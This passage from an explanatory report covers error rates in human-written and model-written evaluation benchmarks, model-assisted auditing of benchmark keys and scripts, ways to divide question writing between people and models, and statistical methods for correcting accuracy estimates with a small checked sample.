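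## Dividing the work between people and models

So far, human-written questions have been the standard for judging generated ones, but they contain errors too. A developer who finds that 8% of a cleaned, model-written set is still bad should compare that figure with the share of bad questions expected in a human-written set.

### Errors in human-written benchmarks

Students collected the questions in MMLU, the exam that YourBench imitated, from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual review of 5,700 of them and estimates that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, such as wrongly copied answer keys or missing context. In virology, the rate was 57%. Virology was also one of the subjects in which models scored higher on YourBench's copy than on the original, possibly because of the errors in the original.

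In a preprint dated 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for more wrong keys by giving 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong for 63 of them, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right for 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts answered the other with an option that neither the key nor the models had given.

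One disputed question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

The earlier manual review had corrected 34 of the 63 keys. Yue and Vance identified the other 29 themselves. They presumably knew that 12 models had rejected each key, which may have made them more willing to reject it too.

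The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions, but the method misses many errors. Reviewers had corrected 85 keys in the same set of questions, and the method flagged only 34 of them, or 40%. It requires all 12 models to disagree with the key, so it misses an error if even one model has memorised the published key. If the method finds 40% of all wrong keys, the total is about 63 / 0.4, or 158, which is 2.9% of the questions. The true number may be higher, since the errors that reviewers notice are probably also the ones that models detect.

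Agreement among fewer or weaker models is less reliable evidence that the answer key is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that three models unanimously contradicted the key on 134 of 1,500 questions about images, but calls these only candidate errors. When two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance.

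Benchmarks that ask a model to write and run a program have more parts that can contain errors. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and software environment and asks it to find contradictions between them. They tried it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had reviewed several times. BenchGuard found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. One instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Another asked for molecules in a chemical notation, but the scoring script searched for drug names, so a model that followed the instruction would fail.

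These 12 defects are a minimum, because nobody knows what BenchGuard missed. The second benchmark, BIXBench, allows a better estimate of what BenchGuard misses, because experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its bioinformatics tasks and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 issues. Five models together found 20 of the 24, and the best single model found 13. All five also flagged an issue the experts had not marked, in which one reference program drops two samples that the instructions never mention.

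In the largest audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, along with each task's files. The model flagged a major issue, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7% of the tasks, and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share flagged with major issues ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety, and was 17.1% for retrieval and RAG.

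To check these findings, Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major issues from 12 well-known benchmarks by hand. They found 73% fully correct and 91% at least partly correct. With only 56 issues reviewed, the true share that is fully correct could be anywhere from 60% to 83%. They also compared the audit with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, had made without seeing it. Of the 21 problems the maintainers fixed, the audit had found 14 exactly and three in part. For this comparison, the auditor could also read records of models attempting the tasks.

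The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks suspected of having a major issue. If every flagged task had one major finding and 73% of findings were right, about 19% of tasks would have a major issue. The true share could be higher, because flagged tasks have 1.6 major findings on average, which raises the chance that at least one is right, and the audit also misses problems. The 25.7% is also not a rate for human authors, since many of the 168 benchmarks date from 2025, when developers commonly used models to write part of the material.

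XRAG's raw error rate of 56% isn't comparable with any of these figures, because it describes first drafts, while the human-written sets had been through at least some selection or review before publication. The closest counterpart to MMLU's 6.49% is the 8% or more that remained in XRAG after cleaning. Even these two rates come from different kinds of test, because MMLU provides no documents and a question about two articles can go wrong in more ways. The studies also define errors differently. Yue and Vance counted only wrong answer keys, BenchGuard counted faults in scripts, which ordinary questions don't have, and XRAG's annotators also rejected questions that sounded unnatural.

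In a fair comparison, people and models write questions from the same documents, and the checkers don't know who or what wrote each question. Kell and colleagues did this for clinical questions, and most of the medical students' drafts failed too, so a developer should budget for checking questions whether people or models write them.

### Four ways to divide the work

| Who does what | Suits | Main weakness |
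|---|---|---|
| A model drafts and people check | Large sets, private documents and tests that need frequent renewal | Questions may be easier and more specific than real ones |
| People write, following instructions first tried on a model | A few hundred hard questions that link many documents | Slow to renew |
| Experts define the scope and context, and a model writes | Specialised uses that outsiders know little about | Someone still has to supply or check the answers |
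| People write and models audit | Existing sets, and tasks with code and scoring scripts | False alarms, and errors that the auditing models share |

**A model drafts and people check.** This is XRAG's method, and it saves money when checking a question takes much less time than writing one. Suppose that a person's time costs *w* to write a question and *c* to check one, and that generating a draft costs almost nothing. Let *y*ₘ be the yield of the model's drafts and *y*ₕ the yield of human drafts. Under the cost formula from the section on manual checking, the model is cheaper if

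*c* / *y*ₘ < (*w* + *c*) / *y*ₕ, or equivalently *y*ₘ / *y*ₕ > *c* / (*w* + *c*).

On Kell and colleagues' clinical questions, GPT-3.5's yield was 59% of the students', well above the 32% needed to save time. The threshold may be similar for multi-document questions. If writing one takes 20 minutes and checking it takes eight, the model's yield has to exceed 29% of the human yield. If the human yield were 90%, the model would need a yield of only 26%. XRAG's pipeline reached 51% with a generator from 2024.

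Cost alone is a poor reason to have people write the questions. The yield a model needs to match human writers on cost rises if the checker has to repeat most of the writer's work, for example by reading a long contract from beginning to end. If checking takes as long as writing, the model needs half the human yield.

Models can also help people decide which questions to reread. Before releasing *IslamicTurathBench*, its developers ran models on the roughly 3,500 questions and flagged those with suspicious results, such as answers on which two model judges disagreed strongly. Experts reread the 462 flagged questions, corrected 112, left 350 unchanged and deleted none, so about three in four flags were false alarms. Rereading 13% of the set is much less work than rereading all of it, but the corrections, which affected 3.2% of the set, cover only errors in flagged questions. Checking a random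 sample of the unflagged questions would show about how many errors remain.

**People write the questions, following instructions first tried on a model.** Krishna and colleagues did this for FRAMES. The trial is useful even if no generated question survives, because a developer can read 100 attempts within an hour or two and see where the instructions could be misread. If the model keeps joining two unrelated questions with "and", some human writers will probably do the same, and one more example in the guidelines can prevent it.

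A trial like this can't predict the mistakes typical of people. Tu and colleagues attribute many benchmark errors to authors who are so used to their own solution that they forget to state the choices behind it. Finding that a model invents facts doesn't help predict these omissions, so someone other than the author has to try each question.

Having people write the questions is best for a test that has to last and treat all the leading models equally. No tested model gains from having written the questions, and people can link more documents than the generator in the FRAMES trial could handle. A team can write a set the size of FRAMES once, but writing a new one every month would be much harder.

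**Experts define the scope and context, and a model writes the questions.** Checking drafts can remove bad questions but can't add questions the model never generated. In *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), experts describe the intended test before a model writes any of it. The researchers worked with an organisation of social workers who observe classrooms in US public schools and ask a chatbot for questions to discuss with teachers.

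The experts' description has eight fields, in three groups:

1. **Population:** who uses the system, and in what circumstances.
2. **Concept:** the ability to test, its definition and its elements. For the social workers, these include the people in a situation, such as a child, a teacher or a guardian.
3. **Instance:** what every example must contain, and what should vary.

The experts also supply real or realistic examples. Truong and colleagues wrote a first version of the description based on an earlier study with the same organisation, and six social workers commented on it until they agreed on every part. The researchers then gave the model the completed description and told it to write a given number of examples and label each with the elements it contains.

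The labels make it possible to measure gaps. Let *G* be the set of groups of elements that the description calls for, *n*(*g*) the number of examples in group *g*, and *p*ₖ a penalty that is highest for an empty group and shrinks as the group approaches *k* examples. Then

coverage = 1 − (1/|*G*|) Σ *p*ₖ(*n*(*g*)).

If the description implies 40 groups, of which four are empty and the rest are full, coverage is 0.9 when the penalty for an empty group is 1. Three other measures assess how varied the examples are, how closely their content resembles that of the experts' examples, and how closely their style does. Because the last two depend on the experts' examples, a generated set that leaves out a common situation will still get a good score if the experts left it out too.

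Truong and colleagues generated examples with four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparison, they also used a simpler prompt containing a two-sentence description of the field and some of the experts' examples. Six social workers each read five examples from each method and consistently found those based on the full description more realistic. The result is encouraging, but a study with six readers from one organisation is weak evidence about other fields.

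The generated examples were also prompts without reference answers, so a developer who needs answers has to combine this method with one of the others. For multi-document questions, staff could list which documents they consult together and why, the model could draft matching questions, and people could check the answers in the usual way.

**People write and models audit.** The main attraction is the low price. BenchGuard's five models audited 50 BIXBench tasks for $14.38 in less than 12 minutes. People then have to sort the results, which in this case were 383 findings, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues took under an hour to sort the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions. They kept 24 as strong possible errors, which described five separate problems.

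Statistics can narrow the search for faulty questions before a language model checks any of them. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses existing test results to flag suspect questions. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that do well overall should also do better on each question, and results on any two questions should not be negatively correlated. A language model examines the questions that break these rules, and experts then review the likely errors. The method requires results from many models, so it suits an established benchmark better than a new one.

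A second model can also check the first model's judgments. For a medical benchmark, *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 answer 612 questions before rating the published keys. Most were questions that leading models had disagreed on or that all 12 tested models had missed. Claude flagged 136 questions, and a reviewer instructed to defend the published key then withdrew 11 of the flags. Removing the other 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and did not change the ranking of the 12 models, except to break one tie.

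No person confirmed those 125 flags. That is a weakness because models share mistakes, and deleting questions where they reject the answer key raises their scores even if the flags were wrong. People should therefore decide whether each flag is right.

### Correcting a large set with a small checked sample

A developer with 2,000 generated questions may be able to check only 200 carefully. A model's score on those 200 is trustworthy but imprecise, while its score on the rest, graded against the generated answers, is precise but biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine the two results and correct the bias. Statisticians used the same correction in surveys long before language models existed, and call it the difference estimator.

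Let *N* be the number of unchecked questions and *n* the number of checked ones. For each question, let *f* be 1 if the tested model's answer matches the generated reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Let *Y* be the same verdict based on the corrected answer, which exists only for the checked questions. The estimated accuracy is

θ̂ = (average of *f* on the *N* unchecked) − (average of *f* − *Y* on the *n* checked).

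Suppose that a model scores 70% on 2,000 unchecked questions. On 200 checked questions, it scores 71% by the generated answers and 78% by the corrected ones. The generated answers therefore understate its accuracy by seven points in the checked sample, and

θ̂ = 70% − (71% − 78%) = 77%.

The precision depends on how many individual verdicts the corrections change. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for right-or-wrong labels. If *p* is the score by the generated answers, *d* the share of verdicts that change and *b* the average correction, it amounts to

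variance = *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*d* − *b*²)/*n*.

In the example, *b* is 0.07. If 16 of the 200 verdicts change from wrong to right and two from right to wrong, *d* is 0.09 and the 95% interval is 77% ± 4.5 points. The 200 checked questions alone would give 78% ± 5.7. Adding unchecked questions soon does little to narrow the interval, because the second term depends only on the checked ones. With 20,000 unchecked questions instead of 2,000, the interval would be ± 4.1 points.

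If the generated answers are bad enough, using them makes the estimate worse. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, therefore give the unchecked data a weight λ between 0 and 1:

θ̂ = λ × (average of *f* on the unchecked) + (average of *Y* − λ*f* on the checked).

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the unchecked questions. The best weight depends on how closely the two kinds of verdict agree, which the developer can calculate from the checked sample. The table shows the effect in the example, with the net correction held at seven points.

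| Verdicts that change | Full weight | Best weight | Checked questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 200 (9%) | 77.0% ± 4.5 | 77.4% ± 3.9 | 78% ± 5.7 |
| 30 of 200 (15%) | 77.0% ± 5.6 | 77.5% ± 4.6 | 78% ± 5.7 |
| 42 of 200 (21%) | 77.0% ± 6.6 | 77.6% ± 5.2 | 78% ± 5.7 |

In the last row, a developer would have done better to discard the 2,000 questions than to give them full weight. Boyeau and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by estimating the accuracy of five image models. The unlabelled pictures increased the effective number of labelled ones by about 50%. They used the models' own confidence in place of human labels, so the gain with generated reference answers could be larger or smaller.

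The method works only if the 200 questions are a random sample from the same set as the 2,000. Questions that a filter flagged as suspicious would have more errors than the rest and make the correction too large. The developer also shouldn't use the 200 to improve the prompts and then to correct scores on the new questions. If checkers see the generated answers and accept some wrong ones, the correction misses those errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which studies a similar mix of human and model checks, lists unrepresentative samples and human errors among the things its analysis doesn't fully cover.

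Even a perfect correction fixes only the reference answers, so the 77% estimates how the model would score on this set of questions if every reference answer were right. If the questions are unnatural, or leave out half of what staff ask about, the 77% is a poor measure of how well the model would serve them. Gill and colleagues' generated questions were easier than human-written ones even when people wrote the answers. To correct for that, the developer needs a sample of real users' questions.

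Unanswerable questions cause a different problem, because they have no correct answer to put in the key. Suppose 20 of the 200 checked questions are unanswerable, and the tested model happens to match the generator's invented answer on six of them. The model still scores 142 out of 200 (71%) against the generated answers, but it gets 140 of the 180 answerable questions right (78%) against the corrected ones.

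Dropping the 20 unanswerable questions and comparing the two scores on the other 180 gives too low an estimate, because the 2,000 unchecked questions still include about 200 unanswerable ones, on which the model's answers mostly don't match the key. By the generated answers, the model got 136 of the 180 right, or 76%, so the correction is about two points and the estimate is 72%.

The developer should instead keep the 20 questions in the sample and count them all as wrong. The corrected score is then 140 out of 200, or 70%, the correction is minus one point, and the estimate is 69%. This estimate is the share of all questions that are answerable and that the model gets right. Dividing it by the share that are answerable, 90%, gives the model's estimated accuracy on answerable questions, 77%. The interval must be wider than before because the 90% is also an estimate. Another solution is to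 accept "the documents do not say" as the right answer to the unanswerable questions, but the test then also measures whether a model admits that it can't answer.

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) found that adding 200 human-written examples helped as much as adding at least ten times as many generated ones. For one dataset, it took more than 17,000 generated examples to match the 200. However, the examples were used to train a small model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the generated ones. The tests were also written by people and came from the same sources as the human examples, which probably favoured those examples.

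The ratio may differ with current generators. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened.

For test questions, a developer can calculate the ratio from the variance formula. In the first row of the table, the 2,000 unchecked questions narrow the interval about as much as checking another 120 to 240 questions would, depending on the weight. So one checked question is worth roughly 8 to 16 unchecked ones in this example, and more if the generated answers are less reliable.
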